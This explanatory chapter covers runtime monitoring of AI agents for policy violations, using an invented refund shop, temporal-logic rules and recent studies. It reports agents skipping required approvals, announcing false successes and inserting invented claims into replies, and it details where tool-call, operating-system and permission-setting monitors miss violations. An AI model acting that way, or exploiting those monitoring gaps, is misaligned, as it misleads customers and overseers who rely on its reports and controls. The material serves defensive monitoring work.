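# Learning to detect violations of rules in AI system behaviour

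## Events, traces, rules and monitors

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as querying a database, sending an email, running a command or paying a refund. Organisations that deploy agents write down what the agents may and may not do. Detecting violations means comparing the record of an agent's actions with these rules and finding where the agent broke them. Computer scientists have checked ordinary programs in a similar way for more than two decades, and they call this runtime verification. But an ordinary program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent's language model picks each step as it goes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the same agent may take different routes through the same task on different runs. There is therefore no single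 behaviour to inspect beforehand, and someone has to examine the runs themselves.

An event is one recorded thing that happened during a run. Most events are tool calls, logged with their arguments (which order, how much money) and results, but a customer's message is also an event. A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the ordered sequence of events in one run. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the user's messages, the agent's tool calls with their arguments, and the tool results. A trace contains only what somebody logged and passed on. In half of one of that paper's data sets, the text given to the checking models left out the agent's tool calls.

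The policy is the written document, and each single requirement in it is a rule. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, prints two policies in full. The shop's agent must establish who the customer is, help only one customer per conversation, and obtain an explicit yes before it cancels, changes, returns or exchanges anything. Even a short policy contains many rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from an airline agent's instructions and obtained 68 about the agent's replies and 36 about the order of its steps.

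A violation is a trace, or a point in a trace, that breaks a rule, whether or not harm follows. An agent can break a rule by doing something forbidden, such as granting a change to an ineligible customer, or by leaving out something required, such as an identity check (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026, *PolicyGuide*). A monitor is a mechanism that reads events and reports or blocks violations.

Whether a trace is a violation depends on the rule applied to it. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, give the example of an agent buying alcohol, which is allowed on a shopping site but not in a workplace procurement system. Nagarajan and colleagues built the same idea into a test. They took a finished trace and wrote two spending limits for it, one a cent above the largest total in the trace and one a cent below, so the same trace complies with the first limit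 and violates the second.

### A shop with four rules

A shop runs a support agent with four tools. The agent can look up orders, request a manager's approval, issue refunds and send email. Its policy has four rules:

1. A refund above $100 needs a manager's prior approval for that order.
2. Refunds to one customer may not exceed $300 a day.
3. Customer data may go only to an address that the customer supplied.
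4. The agent must not make unreasonable promises.

Here is a trace that keeps all four:

1. Customer's message: the $140 lamp in order 5512 arrived broken; she gives an email address for the confirmation.
2. Order lookup, 5512. Result: delivered, $140.
3. Approval request, order 5512, $140. Result: the manager approves.
4. Refund, order 5512, $140. Result: paid.
5. Email to the address from event 1, confirming the refund. Result: sent.

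And here is one, with another customer, that does not:

1. Customer's message: the lamps in orders 7301 and 7302 both arrived broken.
2. Order lookup, 7301. Result: delivered, $140.
3. Order lookup, 7302. Result: delivered, $120.
4. Approval request, order 7301, $140. Result: the manager approves.
5. Refund, order 7301, $140. Result: paid.
6. Refund, order 7302, $120. Result: paid.

Event 6 violates Rule 1. The rule requires approval of the order in question, but the manager approved a refund for order 7301. Every event in the list, including event 6, looks ordinary on its own. Kaptein and colleagues make this their central argument: a database read and an email are each innocuous, but a database read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak.

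Whether a run breaks Rule 2 can depend on events outside its trace. The two refunds here come to $260, which is within the limit. If another run that morning had paid the same customer $90, event 6 would bring her total to $350 and also break Rule 2. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases of this kind, in which an action is valid, appropriate and wanted by the user, but breaks policy because of a fact that the agent could not see. Such an action is still a violation, because the definition does not require intent or carelessness.

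Rules 3 and 4 concern what the agent writes and to whom. For a rule close to Rule 3, Nagarajan and colleagues could label traces with a short script that compares every email recipient with the addresses in the user's messages. Rule 3 itself is a little harder to label because someone must also decide whether an email contains customer data. Nobody has a script that decides what counts as "unreasonable", a word the example includes because real policies contain many like it.

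The shop can sometimes build its rules into the refund tool. In the airline of Yao and colleagues, the booking system rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the policy has detailed rules about bags. The shop's refund tool likewise pays whatever the agent asks it to pay.

Two conventions still need to be set, because published work differs on them. The first is whether a failed attempt counts as a violation. An audit prompt in *MemComposer* (2026) counts a forbidden change to the database as a fault even if the tool rejected it, while Nagarajan and colleagues count a forbidden action only once the tool call succeeds. In the shop, a refund counts when the tool reports it as paid. The second is whether a later report of a violation counts as another violation. If the agent had gone on to email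 the customer about her $120, the email would be an accurate report of a violation and not a new one. The labelling instructions in *CAST* (2026), a work on training tool-using agents, likewise assign the fault to the action and not to an honest report of its outcome.

### Violation, harm, mistake and oddity

Event 6 is a violation without harm, since the shop owed the customer money for her two broken lamps and the manager would very likely have approved both refunds. An agent can also cause harm while following the rules. Suppose a customer mistypes her email address, the agent sends her order details to it, and a stranger reads them. The customer is harmed, but the agent has kept Rule 3 because the address came from her. Wen and colleagues found that content-safety classifiers, which detect harm, miss many plain policy violations.

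A mistake is not always a violation either. If the agent refunds $40 where the customer was due $60, it has made a mistake but broken none of the four rules. *CAST* tells its labellers not to flag a wrong or clumsy choice of tool unless a policy rule is at stake. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "false success", where the agent announces a result that the database does not show, from a "corrupt success", where the result is right but the procedure was wrong. Whether a mistake is also a violation depends on the policy. The shop policy of Yao and colleagues forbids the agent to make up information, so under that policy a false announcement is both.

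Unusual behaviour doesn't always break a rule. An agent that looks up the same order four times and asks a manager to approve a $30 refund is behaving oddly but breaks none of the shop's rules. Monitors can easily confuse oddness with a violation. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk much like the shop, with seven tools and a written procedure, and tried a check that required the procedure's steps in a set order. The check worked perfectly on scripted runs. When a language model ran the desk, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that Mohammadi's main rule checker had passed. These need not all be false alarms, since some runs may have skipped a step that the procedure requires but the main checker does not test for. How many are false alarms also depends on whether the order of steps is itself a rule or only a pattern in the scripted runs.

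Some violations are harmless and routine. The airline policy of Yao and colleagues forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Sharma and colleagues describe a run in which the agent did this four times while cancelling two duplicate bookings. Both cancellations were correct, the customer got what she wanted, and the run received a perfect score on the benchmark. An organisation may reasonably decide that it does not care about this rule. It should then change the policy rather than the monitor, which is working as intended when it reports these violations.

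In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that the benchmark of Yao and colleagues had scored as successes. They judged 27 to 78% of these runs corrupt, meaning that a good result hid a broken procedure, with the share depending on the model and the domain. The range should be read with caution because a language model did the judging, with the researchers reading 131 cases by hand, and because the criteria covered more than rule-breaking, such as ignoring a customer's stated preference. Even 27% is far too high for an organisation to treat the final outcome as evidence that its agent followed the policy.

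The best reason for caring about harmless violations comes from Mohammadi's refund desk. In one set of runs, the agent skips the required eligibility check and refunds the full price of the order. This is harmless when the customer is due the full price, but the same omission leads to an overpayment when the item carries a restocking fee. A monitor that flags only harm would miss the skipped checks until one of them lost money.

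### Before, during and after

A monitor can act at three moments, which differ in what it can still prevent. The first is before an action runs, when the monitor checks the proposed event against the trace so far. In the shop, it would stop the $120 refund before any money moved. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a monitor of this type, which sits between the agent and the database and intercepts only calls that would change data. When it blocks a call, it removes the agent's last turn and sends back an error message with advice on how to proceed. The blocked call therefore disappears from the trace, and an auditor who later counts attempted violations will not find it there.

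During a run, a monitor reads events as they arrive. It may detect event 6 only after the payment, but still in time to stop later events. The monitor of Kang and colleagues checks at each user turn and reports to the agent which steps of the procedure remain open. Monitoring during a run is difficult because the evidence is incomplete. The violating trace contains nothing wrong up to event 5, and Wen and colleagues note that violations often build up over many steps, none of which is decisive.

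After a run, a monitor has the whole trace but can no longer prevent a violation. Checking old traces is still useful because rules change. After an incident, for example, an organisation may want to know whether any agent in the past year emailed an address that no customer had given. Rereading every stored trace for each new rule takes a lot of computation, so Nagarajan and colleagues had a model summarise each trace once, without knowing the later rules, and checked those rules against the summary. For eight rules, this took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per trace, compared with 240,000 for rereading, and accuracy on their main tests was no worse. The summaries lost evidence about the content of messages, which a check of Rule 4 would need.

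In runtime verification, "online" checks happen while the system runs and "offline" checks use a stored record, as in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). Monitors traditionally deliver a verdict without interfering with the program, a condition that *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) states explicitly. Monitors for agents often do interfere, because actions such as issuing a refund or sending an email are hard to undo.

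### Two kinds of monitor and four outcomes

A rule-based monitor evaluates formal rules, which are written so that a program can decide from a trace whether the agent followed them. For Rule 1, the program keeps a list of orders with a manager's approval and checks it at every refund above $100. It always gives the same verdict on the same trace. A learned monitor uses a trained model, which may be a small classifier or a general language model with the policy in its prompt. It can at least attempt Rule 4, but it is not guaranteed to give the same verdict on the same trace. Mohammadi reran one model with the same instructions on a newer version of its serving software, and 111 of 400 verdicts changed. In that test, the model saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. When it saw every step and was instructed to check each one, only 8 verdicts changed.

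Mohammadi also used his desk to test something close to Rule 4. In 50 runs he added one of four invented sentences to an otherwise correct reply, for example that the agent had also cancelled a subscription which appears nowhere in the trace. His rule-based monitor missed all 50 because none of its eight rules covered the reply. The learned monitor with access to every step caught one of the sentences, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught only one of the 42 runs containing the other three. Access to the whole trace was not enough for this monitor, which was a small model with a single prompt, though a stronger model may well do better.

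Any check of one case against one rule ends in one of four ways. Take a crude monitor for Rule 1, which flags a refund above $100 unless the trace contains some earlier approval:

| Case | Rule 1 | Monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 refund on order 5512, after approval for 5512 | kept | passes it | correct pass |
| $150 refund, no approval from anyone | broken | flags it | correct flag |
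| $120 refund on order 7302, after approval for 7301 only | broken | passes it | missed violation |
| $150 refund, which the manager approved by telephone and nobody logged | kept | flags it | false alarm |

The missed violation is easy to fix, since the monitor only needs to compare order numbers. The false alarm is harder to fix because the trace does not contain the telephone call, so the shop would have to change what it records.

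Sorting cases into these four categories also assumes that someone knows the right answer, and even careful people get it wrong. Wu and Gong designed test cases with an intended verdict for each, then read all 600 traces that five models produced on them. They changed 32 of the labels because the agent had not always done what they expected when they designed the case.

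## Stating which events are permitted

Before building a monitor for the shop, someone has to decide which events go into the trace, how much detail each one carries, and which of them the agent may cause. These decisions depend on each other. Rule 2 caps refunds at $300 per customer per day, so each refund event needs a customer identifier and a date as well as an amount. If the log holds only order numbers and amounts, no program can check Rule 2.

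In *On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring*, Sekar, Bowen and Segal (1999) worked through the same decisions for ordinary programs. Their events are system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system for tasks such as opening a file or starting another program. Each event has a name and a list of arguments, and each system call produces two events, one when the program makes the request and one when the operating system has handled it. The shop's refunds also need two events, because a monitor has to read the request to be able to stop a payment, and a refund counts as paid only when the tool returns its result.

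Sekar and colleagues also let an administrator record little in normal operation and more once something looks suspicious. This saves effort but works less well for some rules, such as one that depends on the daily refund total, which will be wrong if the morning's refunds weren't logged.

### The forms a rule can take

A prohibition forbids the agent from doing something, so a single event can violate it. An obligation requires the agent to do something, so it needs a deadline after which not having done it counts as a violation. If the shop required a confirmation email after every refund, a trace without one would show no violation until the run ended or a time limit passed.

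A permission states something the agent may do, so no trace can violate it. "The agent may offer a voucher" matters only where another rule would forbid vouchers. Adding "only" to a permission also prohibits everything outside it. Rule 3 lets customer data go only to an address that the customer supplied, so sending it to any other address is a violation. An exception removes some cases from a prohibition. Rule 1, for example, forbids refunds above $100 except where a manager has approved a refund for that order.

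Some rules that look like obligations are really prohibitions with exceptions. For example, developers often tell coding agents to run the tests before committing (saving a change to the project's history). An agent that never commits has not broken this rule, even if it never runs a test. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces rules on agents from inside the operating system, therefore expresses the rule as a ban on committing unless the tests have passed since the last edit. Such exceptions are common. When a language model translated 607 rules from real projects into ActPlane's notation, 214 needed an "unless".

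The form of a rule does not determine what should happen when the agent breaks it. ActPlane can block an event before it happens, end the offending process just afterwards, or only notify the agent. In the 607 translated rules, 66% of the clauses only notify the agent.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

An allowlist specifies the permitted events and treats any other event as a violation, whereas a list of prohibitions permits any event that is not on it. The two can give the same verdict on every event that the rule writers foresaw, in which case they differ only on unforeseen events.

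Suppose the shop gives its agent a fifth tool, which issues store credit, and nobody updates the rules. A monitor with a list of prohibitions lets a $500 credit through, while a monitor with an allowlist of the original four tools flags even a $5 credit. That flag is correct if the shop meant that the agent may do only what the policy names, and a false alarm otherwise. Whether the agent may do things the policy doesn't name is therefore itself a rule, and the people who write the policy should state it.

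If an allowlist is missing an entry, it stops legitimate work, so somebody complains and the shop fixes the list. A missing entry in a list of prohibitions instead causes a missed violation, which may go unnoticed for a long time. This is a good reason to prefer an allowlist where the shop can write one.

Researchers in computer security faced a similar choice when they tried to detect break-ins from system logs. They had two established methods. Misuse detection searches the log for known attacks and other suspicious patterns, such as a user who logs in at one terminal while still logged in at another. Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal use and flags departures from it. Ko (1996), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System*, found serious gaps in both. Misuse detection reliably catches attacks whose patterns have been recorded, but nobody can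 list every undesired behaviour in advance, and even known attacks have variants that are hard to capture. Anomaly detection requires no knowledge of a system's flaws, and Ko thought it the only workable way to catch an impostor on someone else's account. But normal behaviour is hard to define for many users, some break-ins look normal, and a patient attacker can change their habits gradually to avoid being flagged.

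Ko's alternative was to write down what a program may do and flag everything else. He called this specification-based monitoring and applied it to privileged programs, which run with more rights than the user who starts them. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) bases each specification on the program's function, the system's security policy and general security concepts. Because a specification doesn't depend on known flaws in the program, it can in principle catch an attack through a flaw that nobody has discovered. Ko also published the approach with Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt in 1997.

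Sekar and colleagues give a one-line example for fingerd, a Unix service that provides information about a computer's users. To do this, fingerd needs to start exactly one other program, called finger, and their rule ends the service if it tries to start anything else. Someone writing such a rule needs to know what fingerd is for, but not how anyone might attack it.

In Ko's own tests, his prototype detected several known attacks immediately, but he had written the specifications for programs he already knew to be faulty. This shows that the method works on familiar cases, but the claim that it would also work on unfamiliar ones rests mostly on the reasoning behind the method.

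*Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020), a survey, classes specification-based detection as a branch of anomaly detection, since both flag departures from a norm. The classification is reasonable, but where the norm comes from makes a practical difference. As Sekar and colleagues point out, a person can write rare but legitimate behaviour into a specification, whereas a profile learned from past behaviour tends to flag it. Three cases from the shop show how the methods diverge:

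| Case | Known bad patterns | Profile of past behaviour | Specification of the shop's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $290 refund with approval for that order, the customer's only refund that day and the shop's largest ever | passes it | flags it (false alarm) | passes it |
| A $120 refund with approval for another order, a slip that happens every week | passes it unless someone listed the pattern | passes it as routine | flags it |
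| Customer data sent to an outside address, in a way nobody has met before | passes it | flags it if it looks unusual enough | flags it |

The table makes specifications look better than they are in practice, because it assumes that someone has written a complete and correct one. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a human expert for every program. The database survey rejects the approach for databases, arguing that nobody can specify every legitimate query in advance.

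That objection is much stronger for some agents than for others. The shop's agent has only four tools, so an allowlist of them is easy to write. An allowlist of email recipients is feasible too, since Rule 3 defines one. An allowlist of acceptable sentences is not feasible, nor is one of commands for a coding agent that may need any program on the machine. An organisation will probably combine an allowlist of tools and recipients with prohibitions on what the agent does with them.

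### When rules conflict

Two rules conflict when no action satisfies both. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must refund a broken item within an hour. A customer reports a broken $140 lamp at midnight, when no manager is awake. Rule 1 forbids the refund and the new rule requires it. Whatever the agent does, an accurate monitor will report a violation, which is more the fault of the policy than of the agent.

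The shop needs to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. It could let prohibitions override obligations, which makes sense for payments because a late refund is easier to fix than a wrong one. It could also favour the more specific rule, or the rule issued by the more senior person. Any of these will work as long as the shop chooses before the midnight customer writes in, because a monitor can't apply a priority that its owners haven't set.

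ActPlane settles conflicts between rules with different authors. Only the author of a rule can lift it. A user or platform operator loads rules before the agent starts. The agent may then add rules for itself and for any sub-agents it creates, but it cannot remove or weaken a rule it inherited. It also cannot add a rule that creates the condition for an exception to an inherited rule.

Every addition therefore narrows what the agent may do, and where two prohibitions overlap, the stricter one applies. This is simple and hard to subvert, but it does not settle conflicts between a prohibition and an obligation. ActPlane's design favours the prohibition in that case, so the lamp would not be refunded at midnight. This is because ActPlane enforces prohibitions by blocking an action or ending a process, but responds to an unmet instruction with a notification.

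### The level at which someone records events

One act can leave records at several levels. When a coding agent commits a change, its software may log a tool call, the shell runs the command `git commit`, and the operating system starts the git program, which opens and writes files. The tool call often contains the text of the command, so a rule could refer to either the tool call or the command. But if the agent runs the project's ordinary release script, which makes a commit as one of its steps, the tool call contains only the name of the script. A rule about tool calls that contain "git commit" won't detect this commit, but a rule about starting the git program will.

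Sekar and colleagues chose the lowest level because, they argue, an intruder can damage a computer only through system calls, apart from some attacks on the operating system itself, so a monitor that reads every call misses nothing relevant to that computer's security. They put their monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because programs can easily bypass one placed higher up.

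However, the lowest level is a poor choice for the shop, because a $140 refund appears there as a network connection to a payment service. Rule 1 depends on the amount and the order number, which are visible in the tool call but may be unreadable in the network traffic. The operating system level suits rules about programs or files, but a rule about refunds should apply to calls to the refund tool.

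Zheng and colleagues counted how many real rules call for each kind of evidence. They collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular software projects and extracted 1,361 rules (which they call policies). Language models assigned the labels, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

| What a check has to examine | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
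| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

ActPlane handles the 607 rules (45% of the total) that concern one event or several. Rules about several events are the smallest group, but 81% of the projects had at least one.

Many rules also leave out facts that a check would need. For example, "Run the full test suite" does not name the command to run. Of the 1,127 rules that concern something observable in the system, only 26% named every command and path involved. Most of the rest depended on facts about the project, and about 9% depended on facts about the current task, such as whether the user had asked for the action. A person or model has to supply the missing facts when translating the rule.

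To test whether the level of observation matters, Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 of the 607 rules. For each rule, a language model wrote two compliant traces and three violating ones, which gave 190 traces with 114 violations. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that work on tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of them. One is a language model that approves or blocks each call, another matches text patterns, and the third, FIDES, tracks where the data in a call came from.

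The test was bound to favour ActPlane to some degree, because in two thirds of the violating traces the forbidden effect arose below the level of the tool call, where a monitor of tool calls has little information. In the other third the tool call itself was the forbidden act, and all the systems did about equally well. Zheng and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to memory, since 18 of the 38 rules involve several events and the compared systems do not track earlier events. The result is good evidence that tool-call monitors miss a whole class of violations, but it does not show how common that class is in practice. An organisation like the shop, whose agent has four narrow tools and no shell, should expect a far smaller gain.

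ActPlane also sends the agent an explanation of which rule it broke and how to comply. Zheng and colleagues tested a version without these explanations, and it detected 75.4% of the violations, so the explanations contributed almost nothing to detection. But the agent complied 97.7% of the time after a refusal with an explanation, compared with 31.4% after a refusal without one.

ActPlane intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant traces, against 24 to 28 for the systems that read tool calls. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 errors to rules that were too broad. But the version without explanations, which uses the same engine, had only one such error. A language model judged these outcomes partly by what the agent did afterwards, so the 18 errors probably reflect the agent's reaction to the explanations as well as the breadth of the rules. This makes them hard to interpret as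 a plain false-positive rate.

A further experiment shows what a monitor in the operating system misses. Zheng and colleagues ran an agent on 361 workplace and personal tasks whose instructions could lead to unsafe actions. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane, using rules that a model wrote from the task descriptions alone, stopped the unsafe behaviour in 78 of these. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or in a change inside another service, such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent completed safely without a monitor.

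### Written rules and permission settings

Most developers do not have ActPlane, only the settings that come with their agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads but might not follow. The developer can also set permission rules that allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval if it matches a pattern, such as a command, a file path or a web domain. Other settings restrict access to files and the network, and an organisation can impose settings that its users cannot override.

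Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, checked how many security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files had a matching built-in control. A control counted as a match only if it covered the action, its target, any condition and any required approval, without also blocking many safe actions. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because a deny rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because the controls' patterns cover commands and paths but not the contents of a commit.

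A language model classified 870 passages as security rules and found a match for 144 of them, or 16.6%. This estimate is too high. Yan instructed the model to count doubtful cases as matches, and it tended to count a rule as matched if a pattern could block a command mentioned in the rule, even if the pattern did not cover the rest of the rule. Two security practitioners labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. Weighted to the full collection, their agreed labels confirmed only 35% of the model's matches.

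That would leave about 50 real matches out of 144. The model had also missed about a third of the real security rules in the passages, so the true number of rules was probably about 1,160, not 870. Fifty out of 1,160 is a little over 4%, in line with Yan's main estimate of 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). On a looser standard, where a control only has to target the right command, path or domain, one of the practitioners found matches for 14.3% of the rules. The choice of standard therefore affects the estimate more than sampling error does, but most of the rules have no matching control on either standard.

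The rejected matches involved four kinds of condition that permission patterns cannot express:

- The occasion for an action. A developer wants the agent to run `npm publish`, which releases a software package, only when cutting a release. A deny rule would block every publication, and an ask rule would interrupt every one.
- The content of what the agent writes, as in the rule about committing secrets.
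- The meaning of an action or the state of a system. One file lets a program read a particular data field but never write to it, and a pattern for file paths cannot tell the two apart.
- The flow of data. Another file lets only calls to language models leave the network, which a list of approved domains does not capture.

The condition in the shop's Rule 1 causes the same problem. A pattern that matches the refund tool could require a manager's approval for every refund, even the $20 refunds that the policy lets the agent pay alone. Sekar and colleagues distinguish access control, which limits a program to the rights it needs, from their kind of monitoring, which checks that the program uses those rights as intended. The difficulty arises because the shop's agent needs the right to pay refunds, and its rules are almost entirely about how it uses that right.

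A rule without a matching control may still be enforceable. Yan excluded hooks, which are code that a developer writes to run before or after a tool call. The language model judged that hooks could check about half of the 870 rules, though nobody verified that judgement. This helps to explain why Yan's 4.4% is so far below the 45% that Zheng and colleagues consider enforceable. They counted rules of every kind from popular projects, and included any that a purpose-built notation can express once someone has supplied the missing facts. Yan counted only security rules that existing settings cover completely, and 58% of the projects those rules came from had no stars, GitHub's mark of approval from other users.

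A developer who reads a CLAUDE.md file cannot tell which of its rules a control could enforce. The wording of the rules helps little. The language model, which counted matches generously, found a matching control for 23% of the rules with "never", 19% of those with "do not" and 11% of those with "only", with wide margins of error. Yan proposes that agent software should show beside each rule whether a control backs it, and mark rules without one as advice.

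## Rule-based monitors: checking a trace against a formal rule

The rules that permission patterns cannot express often depend on what happened earlier in the run. Rule 1 of the shop is an example. A $120 refund doesn't show whether a manager approved it, so the monitor must record the approval when it happens.

### An automaton for Rule 1

The usual tool for checking a trace against a formal rule is a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and event. It reads the trace one event at a time and keeps no record of past events except its current state.

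For a single order, Rule 1 needs three states:

- Unapproved, the starting state. A manager's approval for this order leads to Approved, and a paid refund above $100 on this order leads to Violated. Any other event changes nothing.
- Approved. No event changes this state.
- Violated. No event changes this state either.

The automaton ignores approvals for other orders, requests the manager turned down, and refunds of $100 or less. The monitor runs one copy of the automaton for each order number.

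On the compliant trace, the copy for order 5512 stays in Unapproved during the customer's message and the lookup. It moves to Approved at event 3, when the manager approves the refund, and the $140 refund at event 4 changes nothing. The violating trace needs two copies:

| Event | Order 7301 | Order 7302 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer's message | Unapproved | Unapproved |
| 2. Lookup, 7301 | Unapproved | Unapproved |
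| 3. Lookup, 7302 | Unapproved | Unapproved |
| 4. Manager approves refund on 7301 | Approved | Unapproved |
| 5. Refund of $140 on 7301 | Approved | Unapproved |
| 6. Refund of $120 on 7302 | Approved | Violated |

A monitor that blocks violations reads the refund request before the tool runs and looks up the state the request would lead to. If that state is Violated, the monitor blocks the request and leaves the current state unchanged.

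Building the automaton also settles questions the policy left open. Here, one approval covers any number of later refunds on the same order, so the agent could refund the $140 lamp twice without breaking Rule 1. If the shop wants each approval to cover only one refund, a refund above $100 should take the automaton from Approved back to Unapproved.

### A counter for Rule 2

Rule 2 limits refunds to $300 per customer per day, so it depends on a sum. The monitor stores a total for each customer and date, adds every paid refund, and reports a violation when the total passes $300. This is simpler than tracking the sum with a finite automaton, which would have one state for every total from $0.00 to $300.00 and another for a violation, or 30,002 states in all.

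Other runs may have paid the same customer earlier in the day, so the counter has to persist between runs, and simultaneous runs for the same customer have to share it.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, that keeps its counters outside the automaton in this way. At each event, a program compares the counter with the limit and passes only the result, true or false, to the automaton. ContrAgent adds a proposed call to the counter provisionally and removes it if it refuses the call. Without the removal, a refused $60 refund to a customer who had already received $260 would stay in her total, and the monitor would go on to refuse a $30 refund, which Rule 2 allows.

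### The same rule in temporal logic

People who write many rules usually write them as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences, and use a program to turn each formula into an automaton. The main operators are `G` (always), `F` (eventually), `X` (at the next event) and `U` (until). Some versions add a past operator, written here as `P` (at some earlier point).

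Let `refund(n)` be true of an event in which the agent pays a refund above $100 on order n, and `approval(n)` of an event in which a manager approves a refund for order n. Rule 1 is then:

`G ( refund(n) → P approval(n) )`

Read aloud, this is: "At every point in the trace, if the agent pays a refund above $100 on order n, then a manager approved a refund for order n at some earlier point." Standard LTL looks only forward, so there the rule becomes:

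`( ¬refund(n) U approval(n) ) ∨ G ¬refund(n)`

In words, the rule is that either the agent pays no refund above $100 on order n until a manager approves one, or it never pays such a refund at all. The second half is needed because `U` requires the approval to come at some point. Without it, a customer who asked about a delivery date and left would cause a violation, because nobody approved a refund. A refund example by Xiao and colleagues has the stricter form, without the second half, and they state that it requires an approval to occur.

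### What stopping a run can enforce

Rule 1 is a safety property, which means that every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that already breaks the rule, whatever events follow. In the violating trace, that beginning is events 1 to 6. "Safety" here is a technical term unrelated to harm, so a rule about the format of emails can be a safety property too. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, so any finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. "Every complaint is eventually answered" is a liveness property, because an answer may always come later.

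Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break the policy. He derived three conditions:

1. The monitor sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. If the trace so far would become acceptable only through some later event, the run might end before that event, so the monitor has to reject it now. An enforceable policy therefore never allows a later event to repair a rejected beginning.
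3. The monitor must reject an unacceptable run after a finite number of steps.

Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so stopping a run can enforce only safety properties. These include many useful rules. Basin (2012) gives the example of history-based access control, in which earlier events determine what someone may do, and Rule 1 is of this kind.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. An automaton can forbid the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor at the shop could refuse every tool call until the agent answers a complaint, but the agent could still end its run without answering. A monitor that can add its own events has more power. It could send a standard reply whenever a run ends with a complaint open, though the shop might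 not count that as an answer.

### Violated, satisfied or undecided

When a monitor has found no violation so far, either the agent can still break the rule or nothing it does from now on could break it. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) separates these situations by giving a monitor three verdicts. The rule is violated if no continuation of the trace would satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

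Their worked example is a C++ program that must not start a thread (a strand of work that runs in parallel) before it has finished initialising. The formula is `¬spawn U init`, and its monitor has one state for each verdict. The automaton for Rule 1 has the same shape, with Unapproved, Approved and Violated corresponding to the verdicts undecided, satisfied and violated. Once an order reaches Approved, the monitor can stop checking that order. But it can never report Rule 1 as satisfied for all orders while the run continues, because the customer may always bring up another order.

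Bauer and colleagues build such a monitor from a formula by constructing two automata, one that accepts traces that satisfy the formula and one that accepts traces that violate it. Both read events as they arrive. If the first automaton can no longer accept any continuation of the trace, the rule is violated. If the second no longer can, the rule is satisfied. While both still can, the verdict is undecided.

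The combined monitor gives its verdict at the first event after which the outcome can no longer change. In the worst case, its number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so Bauer and colleagues build part of it only as events arrive. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent doesn't build the automaton. After each event, it rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied, and it reports a violation when the remainder simplifies to "false". This takes little computation, but it can detect some violations later than the earliest possible event. Rule 1 has no such delay, because a refund without approval makes the formula false immediately.

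### Complaints, deadlines and secrets

Suppose the shop adds the rule that every complaint is eventually answered, or `G (complaint → F answer)`. With three verdicts, this rule stays undecided on every finite trace, because an open complaint may still be answered and a new one may go unanswered. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split "undecided" in two. The verdict is "possibly false" while a complaint is open and "possibly true" when the agent has answered every complaint so far. Either verdict can change later, but the shop can use it to see whether any customer is still waiting.

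An agent's run ends, and a monitor can then give a definite verdict on the rule. When a session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any open obligation and counts a violation if the agent still does not meet it. The shop has to decide whether the end of the run is the right time to judge, because a member of staff might answer the customer's complaint the next morning, and the agent's trace would not contain that answer.

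Adding a deadline, as in "Every complaint is answered within 24 hours", makes the rule a safety property, because nothing can repair a trace once 24 hours have passed without an answer. A monitor still cannot enforce this rule by stopping the agent, since, as Schneider points out about a similar rule, stopping a program does not stop time. If the deadline is instead ten steps of the agent, the monitor can prevent a violation by ending the run before the tenth step, but the customer still gets no answer.

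Detecting a missed deadline is easier, provided the monitor has a clock. A monitor that reads only the agent's events can't detect that 24 hours have passed until the agent does something else. ContrAgent's software can measure elapsed time, although Xiao and colleagues leave time out of their formal model.

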